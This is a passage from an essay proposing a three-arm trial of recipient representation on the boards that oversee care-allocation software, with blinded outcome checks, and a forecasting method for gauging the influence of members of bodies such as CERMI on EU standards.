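- In one group, the agency interviews recipients and gives the project board a summary.
- Another group gives two recipients seats on the board, with pay and support but only the power to advise.
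- In the last group, the two recipients can also vote, add items to the agenda, demand a test on real cases and get written reasons when the board rejects a proposal.

An organisation of recipients would choose who fills any seats. Researchers would track how many proposals got a reasoned answer and how many faults came to light before launch. Six months later, independent assessors who didn't know which group an agency was in would revisit a sample of recipients and check whether their hours met their needs. Attendance and speaking time shouldn't count as success, though they would be easy to record.

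The researchers should also ask recipients whether they accept the system as fair. If the sceptics are right, seats will make people more willing to accept the software without improving anyone's care. If seats work only when they carry power, care should improve in the last group but not in the one with advisory seats. Sixty agencies might be too few to detect a small improvement, so finding no difference would mainly rule out a large improvement.

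Researchers can't run this kind of trial on a standards committee or the EU's Forum, because there is only one of each. But they could ask all members to write down, before the work starts, the three changes they most want and how likely they think each is. If CERMI had recorded in November a one-in-ten chance that "respect for a disabled person's own wishes" would reach the final template, and the words then appeared, that would be some evidence of influence. The evidence would be stronger if the Commission also explained why it had added them.
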